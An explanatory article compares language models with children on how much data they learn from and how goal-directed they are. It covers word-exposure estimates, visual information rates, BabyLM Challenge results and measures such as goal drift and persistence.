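# Sample efficiency and goal-directedness: language models compared with human learners

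## What do sample efficiency and goal-directedness mean for a person and for a language model?

Sample efficiency measures how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance on a stated task, given what the learner already knows. Goal-directedness is the degree to which an agent uses the abilities it has to reach a given goal. Psychologists and computer scientists apply both ideas to people, other animals and machines, and now use them to compare people with large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. People seem to be far more sample-efficient. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a model takes in a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as a person. People are also usually thought to choose their goals and hold to them, while models are thought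 to drift from their instructions or follow them without fully using their abilities. Both comparisons rest on measurements that depend on what the experimenter counts as data, as prior knowledge and as a goal.

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called parameters or weights, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The network reads and writes text in tokens. A token is usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, so a passage has somewhat more tokens than words.

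*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes model development as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean a vast body of text. In pretraining, the network then receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "the cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of one quarter. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The standard measure of error is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of two bits, one half gives one bit, and certainty gives zero. The program repeats this step for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

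Each shift has to be small, so learning takes many examples. *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) explains why the shifts must be small in game-playing networks, which learn by the same kind of gradual adjustment. Large shifts would overwrite what the network had learned from earlier data.

Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue any text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and receives rewards for good outcomes. The rewards may be based on people's ratings of the answers or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. Many developers also build agents, which combine the finished model with software that lets it browse the web, run programs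 and take many steps in a row towards a goal.

After that, the weights generally stay fixed. People learn language while using it, as *Opening the black box of language acquisition* (2024) points out, whereas a model in use has usually stopped the kind of learning it did in pretraining. It can still adapt to its context, which is everything it can read at the moment: the instruction, any examples, the conversation so far, and the results of its own actions. If the context defines three invented words, a capable model should be able to use them correctly in its next sentence. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, calls this in-context learning. The examples don't change the weights, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so the adaptation lasts only while the text remains in the context, unless surrounding software saves notes and feeds them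 back in.

A language model learns during pretraining, which sets its weights, and in context, from the text in its prompt. According to the review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), learning in context can differ from pretraining in its rate and its built-in biases. The amount of pretraining text is therefore a poor guide to how many examples a model will need in a prompt.

### What the number of examples depends on

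Sample efficiency has a simple formal core. Let e(n) be a learner's average error on new cases after n examples, and let ε be the chosen level of error. The figure of interest is then

N(ε) = the smallest n for which e(n) < ε,

and a lower N means a more efficient learner. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, compared programs that learn Atari video games on a measure of this form. The amount of play they needed to reach a given score halved about every 10 to 18 months. The comparison works because the programs faced the same games and took in their data in the same unit, steps of play.

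An invented card game shows what goes wrong when those conditions vary. A hidden rule sorts cards into winners and losers. Each card a player sees, together with its result, eliminates half of the rules the player still thinks possible. The player passes when only the correct rule is left, because the errors then stop. Ana has played similar games and considers only 8 rules, including the correct one, so she needs 3 cards. Ben has never played and considers 1,024 rules, so he needs 10. They reason in the same way, and the difference comes entirely from what Ana knew beforehand. If the hidden rule were instead one of Ben's 1,024 but not one of Ana's 8, Ben would still need 10 cards and Ana would never pass. Which player learns from less also depends on what is counted. If Ana has to look at each card in the original game five times to take it in, and Ben only once, she needs fewer cards than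 Ben (3 rather than 10) but more looks (15 rather than 10).

Ana started the game with an inductive bias, an assumption held in advance about which patterns are likely. Botvinick and colleagues attribute the slowness of neural networks to the small steps of training and to weak inductive bias. A network with a weak bias can fit a very wide range of patterns, so it needs a lot of data to single one out. A strong bias helps only when it suits the material, as Ana discovers in the changed game.

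The level of error chosen as the target can also reverse a ranking. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built models that stop at intervals and make extra passes over the text they have just processed. On unfamiliar computer code, a model that made four passes in total needed 2.39 times fewer tokens of context to match the loss that an ordinary model reached after about 16,000. Near the start of the text, though, the models with extra passes did worse than the ordinary one, so an experimenter who set a less demanding target would have ranked the ordinary model as the faster learner.

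Sample efficiency is hard to compare between a person and a language model because both their data and their tests differ. A count of words leaves out most of what a child sees and touches. Meister (2022), in *Learning fast and slow*, faced a similar difficulty in comparing animals across very different tasks, so he used information theory to plot the information an animal extracts against the number of experiences it needs. Researchers also tend to give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of support, and Frank thinks this could explain much of the apparent gap. He still expects a gap under matched tests, since adults pass most of the evaluations that models take and have encountered far less language.

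### Evolution, a lifetime and the task at hand

*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) sorts natural learning into three nested timescales, with slower learning providing prior knowledge for faster learning. Over generations, evolution builds in knowledge that holds everywhere, such as a basic grasp of how objects behave. Over a lifetime, a person learns how video games generally work, or how to get around a city. Within a single task, the same person learns one new game or finds one restaurant in a strange town. Wang gives the example of place cells, neurons that each tend to fire only when an animal is in one particular spot. The tendency to form these cells is innate, but the animal learns the map of its surroundings from experience.

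A language model also acquires what it knows on three timescales.

| Timescale | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest | Evolution shapes the brain, its ways of learning and its drives | Engineers design the network and its training method |
| Middle | A lifetime of experience changes the brain | Pretraining and post-training set the weights |
| Fastest | Minutes or hours of practice on the task | Examples and feedback in the current context, with fixed weights |

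The pairing is useful, but no row is an exact match. Evolution gave infants more than engineers give a new network, which starts with random weights and very weak assumptions about the world. Pretraining has to make up some of the difference, so people often compare it to evolution instead of childhood. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), objects that the genome has no room for a pretrained brain. The human genome comes to about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. On his account, evolution found good settings for learning and good loss functions (the quantities that learning reduces), and each lifetime still has to do the equivalent of training. Botvinick and colleagues likewise credit evolution with the brain's architecture and learning procedures, which makes evolution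 more like designing a network than pretraining it.

Patel's argument counts against the idea that evolution wrote finished knowledge into the genome connection by connection, but it doesn't establish how much data a compact head start can save. Ana started with 8 possible rules and Ben with 1,024. Her advantage amounts to seven bits of information and saved her seven cards. If each card had eliminated only one in a hundred of the remaining rules, the same seven bits would have saved her more than 480 cards.

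The middle row doesn't show that people and language models differ in who controls their supply of data. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) points out that a person can learn only from what one lifetime provides, and that people and machines differ in which limits on learning can be changed. Engineers who want a better model can add text. Developers therefore choose the size of a training set, and it may be well above the minimum needed, which is the amount that determines sample efficiency.

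People and language models look most alike when they learn on the fastest timescale, but counting the examples they need there leaves out the slower learning that came before. Botvinick and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Harlow in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, wherever it was placed. After six tries the experimenter brought out a new pair, and repeated this with many pairs. Eventually the monkeys guessed on the first try with a new pair and chose correctly on the other five. They had learned from one example, but it had taken a long succession of pairs to acquire that skill. A neural network trained on a version of the same task, with its weights changing slowly across many pairs, also came to learn from a single try.

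Most disputes over whether machines learn slowly depend on which of these timescales each side has in mind. Patel says that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which counts only the task itself. Including sixteen years of waking life, at 15 hours a day, would add nearly 90,000 hours and make the human total more than four thousand times larger. Patel maintains that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data even on this longer count, though he offers no calculation. For language, Lee and colleagues describe models as many orders of magnitude less sample-efficient than people in pretraining, and as much more efficient in context but still behind people. They give this as background and did not test people themselves. Their descriptions of pretraining and in-context learning can both be true of the same kind of model because the first compares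 a training run with a lifetime and the second considers only the task at hand.

### Four questions about goals

Goals, too, can form slowly or quickly. In people, hunger comes from evolution, an ambition to practise medicine grows over years, and the goal of finding a restaurant may form and be met in one evening. In a model, post-training rewards some kinds of behaviour over others, and the immediate goal usually comes from an instruction in the context. Asking whether people or models are "better at goals" combines at least four separate questions.

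One question about goal-directedness is which goals a learner chooses when nobody sets any. A child alone with a box of blocks may build with them, sort them or throw them. An experimenter can put a model into a game without instructions and record what it attempts. These choices can't be scored in the ordinary sense, because no choice counts as failure without a set goal.

Goal-directedness, unlike sample efficiency, concerns how hard a learner tries relative to its ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a model's tendency to apply its resources and capabilities to a goal it is given. Results alone cannot measure this, because a weak chess player who thinks hard about every move is highly goal-directed and still loses. Psychologists test people's persistence by measuring how long they carry on with a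 task. In a progress ratio task, each further reward of the same size takes more work than the last; in an anagram test, some sets of letters cannot form a word. The same measure can mislead when applied to a language model because, as Everitt and colleagues warn, a model that has to produce the same output repeatedly can get stuck in a loop. A long run of attempts may then reflect a fault in text generation rather than effort.

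Goal drift is a gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from the goal it first received. A student who works hard for an hour and then spends the afternoon on something else has drifted, but a student who spends the afternoon on the right subject with little effort has not. For a model, time is measured in tokens or steps since the instruction. Changing plans for a good reason is not drift, and neither is following a new instruction from the user. A model's behaviour can also vary across separate attempts at one task. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that varies from one attempt to the next instead of recurring in the same direction.

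A goal can be assigned, by an instruction or an experimenter, or chosen by the learner. People commit more readily to goals they value, according to research that Everitt and colleagues cite, so the same person may abandon a psychologist's anagrams after ten minutes and spend ten years restoring a boat. Comparing a model's behavior on an assigned chore with that person's work on the boat would therefore change both the kind of learner and the kind of goal. The two kinds of goal can also be hard to separate. An employee with orders to raise sales decides which customers to call, and a model that picks a goal because its prompt invited it to is still following an instruction.

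## How much more data does a language model see than a child?

On published figures, a recent language model trains on roughly 100,000 to 300,000 times as many words as a child has heard by the age of 13. Both numbers are estimates, because nobody has recorded a whole childhood and many companies keep the size of their training sets secret. The ratio also covers only language. If vision is included, a 12-year-old may have taken in several times more information than the largest of these text corpora holds, or far less, depending on where between the eye and the mind it is measured.

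### The words a child hears

Several estimates start from recordings that researchers made in the Denver area between 2006 and 2009. Children aged 2 to 48 months, from 329 English-speaking families, wore a small recorder in a pocket for a whole day about once a month. Software called LENA (Language Environment Analysis) picked out nearby adult voices and estimated the number of words spoken. The average was about 12,300 adult words in a 12-hour day, and it did not rise with age after the first five months. The software counted both speech addressed to the child and speech the child overheard, but not television or other children.

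At that rate a child hears about 4.5 million words a year. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses a slightly higher figure from the same project, 13,000 words a day, and calculates 19 million words in the first four years. Estimates for later ages are extrapolations. The usual figure of 100 million words by early adolescence comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on a child-sized amount of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) assumes 2 to 7 million words a year, which gives 24 to 84 million by age 12, and rounds up to 100 million. Thirteen years at the Denver average would give 58 million, although older children also encounter words through reading and school, which the recordings didn't capture.

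There are too few transcripts to settle the matter. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) reports that CHILDES, the main archive of conversations with children, holds only about 29 million words of English. At the Denver rate, one child would hear that many in about six and a half years.

Other estimates multiply an hourly word rate by the hours a child is awake. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) reports published rates of 600 to 3,000 words an hour, depending on social class and on whether overheard speech counts. A low rate of 600 words for 8 hours a day gives 32 million words over 18 years. A middling rate of 1,800 words for 12 hours a day gives 142 million. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, and gives a total of about 200 million tokens by adulthood. That total works out if a person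 is awake for 15 hours a day and each word counts as one token. His hourly rate is about twice the Denver average, which leaves out reading.

Reading accounts for more of people's language input as they get older. Frank estimates that a 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week may have encountered 400 million words, about half of them in print. His low estimate is about 30 million words, for a 20-year-old who grew up around little speech and gained nothing from reading.

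Families differ almost as widely. *Growing Up in a Digital World*, which used the same software with 84 two-year-olds, recorded between 4,228 and 34,418 adult words a day. In Denver, children whose mothers had a college degree heard 24 per cent more than the rest, though the groups overlapped a lot. Bergelson (2019) also found that North American children heard more speech directed at them when their mothers had more education. But in the largest of these samples, with more than 40,000 hours of audio from 1,001 children around the world, socioeconomic status did not explain how much adult talk children heard (Bergelson, 2023). Part of the disagreement may arise because the 2019 study measured speech directed at children and the 2023 study measured adult talk in general, but the Denver recordings also measured adult talk in general and still showed a difference.

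None of this variation closes the gap with models. Frank points out that even a child who hears far less language than most can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

### The tokens a model reads

Frank's 2023 comparison used GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion. Training sets have since grown much larger. An essay on the forum LessWrong lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Developers released these four models in 2024 and 2025 with weights that anyone can download. The figures for the leading closed models are only guesses, such as Patel's range of tens to hundreds of trillions.

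To compare these totals with a child's words, we need to convert tokens to words. A token of English text averages about four characters, and a word with the space after it averages five or six, so a token is roughly three quarters of a word. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens are therefore about 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times the child's 100 million. The conversion is rough because the corpora also contain computer code and other languages, but an error of a few tenths hardly matters in a ratio this large.

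The table repeats the calculation for other people and other corpora. Each cell gives the number of words in the corpus divided by the number of words the person has encountered. The last column is hypothetical and uses 200 trillion tokens, five times the largest published figure above.

| Person | Words met | 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3.1) | 36 trillion tokens (Qwen 3) | 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
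| Age 20, little speech, no reading (Frank) | 30 million | 380,000 | 900,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Age 13, at the Denver average | 58 million | 190,000 | 460,000 | 2,600,000 |
| Early teens, BabyLM's round figure | 100 million | 110,000 | 270,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Adult, at Patel's hourly rate | 200 million | 56,000 | 140,000 | 750,000 |
| Age 20, heavy reader (Frank) | 400 million | 28,000 | 68,000 | 380,000 |

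The ratio depends as much on the choice of person as on the choice of model. It falls about thirteenfold from the first row to the last and rises by the same factor from the first corpus to the last.

Writers often state the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which can obscure some large differences. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but the paper's own figures, 15 trillion tokens and 100 million words, differ by about five orders of magnitude.

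Frank's "four or five orders of magnitude" and Patel's "close to a million fold" differ mainly in how much data they assume models see. They nearly agree about people, since Frank's upper estimate of the speech a 20-year-old has heard is about 200 million words, the same figure Patel uses. Patel's range for models begins in the tens of trillions of tokens, and dividing 10 trillion by 200 million gives a ratio of 50,000. The ratio is 500,000 at 100 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion, so the million-fold figure is a guess about models whose training data is secret. The four published corpora give ratios of 75,000 to 200,000 by Patel's method, which means Frank's "five orders" is still a fair description of models whose training data is public.

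The ratio has also grown quickly for a reason unrelated to learning ability. Developers chose to train models on more text, possibly more than a model needs. Qwen 3 was trained on about 26 times as many tokens as Chinchilla, while the number of words children hear did not fall.

Researchers who train models on child-scale corpora usually run through the text several times, whereas an infant hears each utterance once. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) found between 3 and 10 passes in most of the work it reviewed. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words has processed a billion words, so the claim that it learned from "a child's amount of data" holds for the distinct text but not for the total processed. The BabyLM organisers now allow at most ten passes.

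The language differs in kind as well as amount. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* reports an average of 4.5 tokens per sentence in speech to children and about 15 in the models' training text. A million words of speech to children has simpler grammar and a narrower vocabulary than a million words of web text.

### What comes in through the eyes

A child also sees, and by some counts vision reverses the comparison. The best-known estimate comes from slides that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented at Harvard in 2024. The LessWrong essay sets out his arithmetic. The two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, have about 2 million fibres between them. LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second, a byte being 8 bits, and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

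2 million × 10 bytes × 57.6 million ≈ 1,150 terabytes

A text corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes. The four-year-old has therefore received about 57 times as much data as the model. A 12-year-old has been awake for about three times as many hours, which raises the ratio to about 170.

The essay argues that 10 bytes a second is too high, based on a laboratory measurement. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded electrical pulses from the ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. They showed each film 60 to 100 times. A cell's pulses varied over the course of a film, partly because of the scene, but they also varied between showings of the same film. The variation between showings had to be noise, so the researchers subtracted it. The remainder averaged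 6 to 13 bits a second per cell, depending on the type of cell, or about 875,000 bits a second across the roughly 100,000 ganglion cells in a guinea pig's retina. A human retina has about ten times as many, which suggests a total near 10 million bits a second.

That makes about 10 bits per fibre each second, an eighth of the 10 bytes LeCun had assumed. The essay also counts both eyes as providing 1.2 times the data of one, instead of twice, because they see largely the same scene. With 200 million waking seconds by age 12, a little more than LeCun's rate implies, the child's total falls to about 300 terabytes.

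The estimate for text needs correcting too. The largest corpus on the essay's list has 40 trillion tokens, four times LeCun's figure. Much of a text is predictable from what came before, as the "u" after a "q" is, so a token carries less information than the 2 bytes it takes up in a file. The essay puts the unpredictable part at about one bit per character, or 4 bits per token. The result at age 12 depends on which of these assumptions we use.

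| Visual input by age 12 | Text corpus | Visual input ÷ text |
|---|---|---|
| 3,450 terabytes (LeCun's rate) | 10 trillion tokens, 2 bytes each: 20 terabytes | about 170 |
| 3,450 terabytes (LeCun's rate) | 40 trillion tokens, 2 bytes each: 80 terabytes | about 43 |
| 300 terabytes (rate from Koch and colleagues) | 40 trillion tokens, 4 bits each: 20 terabytes | about 15 |
| 300 terabytes (rate from Koch and colleagues) | 40 trillion tokens, 2 bytes each: 80 terabytes | about 4 |

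The essay's preferred figure, 15, is the more consistent of the two lower ones because it compares information with information rather than with file size. It is probably still too high, because Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, while noting that neighbouring cells partly repeat one another. The rate per cell is also uncertain. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites measurements of 13 to 21 bits a second in guinea pigs, but only 2 to 3 in rabbits shown flashing spots.

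### Why a bit from the eye is not worth a bit of text

The range from 4 to 170 still rests on the assumption that the optic nerve is the right place to count. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, traces visual information from the retina into the brain. About 10 billion bits a second reach the retina and about 1 million leave it, which is a tenth of the rate that Koch's measurements imply for a person. Only about 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex, and conscious awareness may handle 100 or fewer. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the speed of human thought lower, at about 10 bits a second. One of its arguments is based on the game Twenty Questions, in which a player thinks of an item within a few seconds, and twenty yes-or-no answers (20 bits) can single it out from about a million.

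The number of bits a child has seen depends on which of these rates is used. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, and in that time about 250 gigabytes have reached the entrance to the visual cortex. The 40-trillion-token corpus, at 4 bits a token, holds 80 times as much. At 10 bits a second, the child's total is 250 megabytes and the corpus is 80,000 times larger, which is close to the ratio that comes from counting words. Neither total measures what the brain learns from, since people also learn without being aware of it.

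Even with a more accurate measurement of the eye, counting bits would have another problem, because a bit helps a learner only if it rules something out. In the card game described earlier, each card eliminated half of the remaining rules. If the maker had printed a different landscape photograph on every card, each card would have carried millions of extra bits, but Ben would still have needed ten cards. Much of what passes down the optic nerve is just as unhelpful for learning a language or a chess opening. At Koch's rate, a child who looks at a bedroom wall for a minute receives hundreds of millions of bits, and almost all of them repeat what arrived in the first second.

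Text is different because people have already selected what to include. A sentence such as "the bridge closed because of ice" records, in a few dozen bits, what somebody thought worth telling. But text is poor evidence about some things. Watching a glass roll off a table, for example, may teach someone more about how it moves than reading a page of description. How useful a bit of visual data is compared with a bit of text therefore depends on the task, so a single ratio of visual data to text can't show whether the child or the model had more evidence.

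Patel tries to get around this by converting all of a person's sensory experience into tokens, and guesses that the total by adulthood is tens to hundreds of billions. By that count, even Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens are at least fifteen times a person's total. According to the LessWrong essay, the same experience, measured in the tokens a multimodal model would use, plausibly matches or exceeds the largest corpora. Patel doesn't explain how he reached his estimate. A total of 100 billion tokens, which is within his range, would mean about 280 for every waking second of an 18-year childhood, or roughly 1,100 bits at 4 bits a token. This implies that only about one in ten thousand of the bits leaving the eyes is worth keeping, which may be enough for learning to talk but not for learning physical skills such as catching a ball.

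A fair count also has to include the images and video that models train on. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who commented on the essay, objects that it compares sighted people's visual data with only the text data of models that also train on images. He doesn't know how many bytes those images would add, but he guesses a lot. He also wants the same chart to include blind and deafblind people, which would help test whether sensory data explains the gap at all. Video would change the totals fastest. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 55,000 hours, so a model trained on 100,000 hours of video would have nearly twice the child's viewing time, and a count of text tokens would include none of it.

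## What can a model learn from a child's share of language?

A model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by the early teens, can pick out the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for adults. The same model does only slightly better than guessing on simple questions about the everyday world, and models of this size often fail on the kinds of grammar that linguists consider hardest to learn. Most of the evidence comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023.

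### How the BabyLM Challenge works

Entrants train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. At the Denver average, a child hears 10 million words in a little over two years. In the first round, everyone in these two tracks used the same corpus. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 per cent of it was transcribed or scripted speech, such as conversations and film subtitles, and that about 40 per cent came from sources meant for children or suitable for them. Since 2024, entrants have been allowed to use their own text within the word limit.

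The limit applies to the amount of text, and until 2025 entrants could train on that text as many times as they liked. ELC-BERT, the winner in 2023, made more than 450 passes over the larger corpus and more than 2,000 over the smaller one. When Wilcox and colleagues retrained it with only 20 passes, its scores fell slightly, to the level of the other leading entries. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) found in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that entries in the next round tended to score higher if they used more computation. This favoured well-funded research groups, which was one reason the organisers introduced the ten-pass cap in 2025.

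The main grammar test, BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, illustrate it with this pair:

- Mary likes her bike.
- Mary like her bike.

The testing program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences and counts a success if the correct one is more probable. The model doesn't have to explain the mistake, or even say which sentence is wrong. Suppose a model gives "likes" a probability of 1 in 200 after "Mary", and "like" only 1 in 5,000. If it gives the other words the same probabilities in both sentences, it passes. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

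GLUE is a collection of tasks that test understanding. In one task, the model must decide whether "Three tall boys are playing soccer" implies "Some boys play sports". The organisers train each small model further on labelled examples before testing it on such a task. In 2025 they looked for a way to avoid this step, but Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that models with so little pretraining do not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. In 2024 the organisers added a third test to the competition, EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge), which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a plausible scenario than to an implausible one.

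### The winners, and the comparison with Llama 2

The table compares the winners of the first two rounds with two models trained on far more text. RoBERTa-base is about the same size as GPT-BERT, while Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, several hundred times as many. The GPT-BERT scores come from *GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024), and the rest come from Wilcox and colleagues.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP (grammar) | GLUE (understanding) |
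|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 10 million words | 80 | 74 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 100 million words | 85 | 78 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 10 million words | 81.2 | 76.5 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million words | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion tokens | 87 | 79 |
| Llama 2 70B | about 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 84 |

GPT-BERT combines two training methods that designers had usually used separately. A causal model, such as GPT, predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked model, such as BERT, predicts hidden tokens in a passage from the text on both sides. To predict the missing word in "Mary ... her bike", a causal model can use only "Mary", while a masked model can also use "her bike".

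Causal and masked training were hard to combine because they place their predictions differently. A network produces an output at every position in the text. In a causal model, the output at each position predicts the next word, while in a standard masked model, the prediction of a hidden word appears at that word's own position. Charpentier and Samuel moved the masked prediction one place earlier, so that in both exercises the output at position k predicts token k + 1. One set of weights can then learn from both, with the same measure of error. They made two copies of the corpus, one for each exercise, and gave the final model fifteen parts of masked training to one part causal.

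A model that spent one sixteenth of its training on the masked exercise scored 4.2 points higher on BLiMP than a purely causal one when each could read in both directions. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because the purely causal model had not been trained to use the words that come after a gap. The best BLiMP score came from a mix of seven parts masked to one part causal.

GPT-BERT won before the competition limited training to ten passes over the data. The larger version trained for 15,625 steps of about 2 million tokens each, or 31 billion tokens. Assuming three words for every four tokens, that is more than 200 passes over 100 million words.

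Press reports that GPT-BERT beat Llama 2 70B on some benchmarks are correct for grammar, though Charpentier and Samuel's table of results doesn't include Llama, so the scores compared here come from two different rounds. GPT-BERT scored 86.1 on BLiMP and 76.8 on a supplement that covers dialogue and other patterns, against 84 and 75 for Llama. These margins of about two points may not reflect a real difference, because the organisers filtered the test sentences slightly differently from year to year. Llama did better on GLUE, by 84 to 81.5, even though it had only seen examples in its prompt while GPT-BERT had trained on each task. ELC-BERT had also scored slightly higher than Llama on BLiMP a year before GPT-BERT.

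GPT-BERT also had the advantage on BLiMP of using the words on both sides of each token. Llama uses only the words to the left, so a fairer comparison is with a small model that does the same. The organisers trained GPT-2, an older causal (left-to-right) design, on 100 million words as a simple baseline, and Bazin and colleagues give its score as 75, nine points below Llama's. Among masked models, RoBERTa-base scores less than a point above GPT-BERT. On this test, more text and a larger network seem to help causal models much more than masked ones.

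No entry beat GPT-BERT in the 100-million-word track in 2025. The organisers had retrained it as a baseline within the ten-pass limit, and its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks. The winning entry, which learned to restore text with varying amounts hidden, averaged 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, the winner narrowly beat the baseline, 58.3 to 57.3.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for the 2026 workshop, in which models learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. Edman and Fraser's entry, described in *Qwenfant* (2026), led the track when they submitted it and scored 11 points above their baseline. They used a larger model, split text into single characters, and had a large language model summarise the English texts and translate them.

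The word limit covers the rewritten text but not the much larger amount of text used to train the rewriting model. GPT-BERT has the same problem, because a third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories generated by a large language model. The Cosmopedia text did little for its grammar, though. When Charpentier and Samuel trained the 10-million-word version on the BabyLM corpus alone, its score dropped by only 0.2 points on BLiMP and 2.0 on EWoK.

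### Imitating childhood has helped little

Many entrants have tried to copy some feature of how children learn, but most attempts have made little difference to the scores. The most popular idea is to order the text from easy to hard, since adults speak simply to infants and in longer sentences to older children. Wilcox and colleagues found only marginal gains from this ordering in 2023. The CLIMB team varied vocabulary size, the measure of difficulty and the training objective, and none of its orderings helped consistently.

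In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman found that a small network could learn sentences with embedded clauses only if it started with simple sentences or with a limited memory. Rohde and Plaut repeated the test in 1999 with more realistic text and found that holding back the complex sentences could hinder learning. The BabyLM results favour Rohde and Plaut. Ordering has worked better when it depends on the model's progress, as in the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track, whose training concentrated on the hidden tokens it predicted poorly. Bazin and colleagues note that such schedules may have little to do with how children learn.

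Speech addressed to children has had mixed effects as training text. In one experiment that Bazin and colleagues review, GPT-2 models got the same score on BLiMP whether they were trained on conversations with children or on Wikipedia, with 4.3 million words in each case. In another, a corpus made mostly of speech gave better results than Wikipedia. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track used no child-directed speech. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and models probably learn in different ways, because all of a young child's input is speech or signing, but the proportion of speech in a corpus makes no consistent difference to a model.

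Conversation with a teacher has not produced better scores either. The 2025 round had a separate track in which a larger model could correct or grade the small one, a little as a parent might. The winner used reinforcement learning, with a Llama model rewarding the small model's story completions for coherence, readability and creativity. The winning model averaged 54.4 on the language tasks. The organisers' baseline, in which the teacher rewrote the small model's sentences, averaged 54.1, and GPT-BERT had reached 63.0 from plain text.

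These tests may miss some of what conversation teaches, because most compare the probabilities of ready-made sentences and none requires a model to hold a conversation. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a project in which training small models on dialogue with a teacher made their replies more grammatical and coherent.

Training on images as well as text has not helped so far. No entry that combined the two beat the organisers' baselines in 2024. The only such entry in 2025 averaged 49.0 on the language tasks, against 55.8 for the better baseline. Part of the reason may be that the competition supplied images in a processed form that limited what a model could learn from them.

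### Models trained on individual children's experience

BabyLM's corpora mix conversations from many homes with books and subtitles, so they don't match what any one child hears. In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues trained models on what individual children heard. Twenty English-speaking families recorded daily life at home from the child's point of view when the children were 6 to 36 months old, and software transcribed the speech. The transcripts range from about 1,000 to about 725,000 tokens per family and total 2.8 million, about half a year of speech at the Denver average.

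The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-BERT on each family's transcript, on mixtures of families and on the whole set. They repeated each run five times with different random starting weights. They tested grammar with Zorro, which is similar to BLiMP but keeps to words young children often hear. The larger GPT-2 averaged 55 per cent when trained on single families, 58 per cent on the largest family and 67 per cent on all twenty together. On EWoK, which tests world knowledge, the averages were within half a point of 50 per cent, the score for guessing. They were almost as low on a test of whether a model infers that an invented kind of animal shares the traits of its larger group.

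The transcripts may be too short for a model to learn about the world from them. Feng and colleagues also trained the models on 10 to 200 million words of simple dialogues between children and adults, written by GPT-4. Scores on all four tests rose by a roughly constant amount each time this corpus doubled. The researchers suggest that the artificial dialogues may be richer in content than real family talk. Richness is hard to separate from quantity here, because their largest real corpus is less than a third the size of the smallest artificial one.

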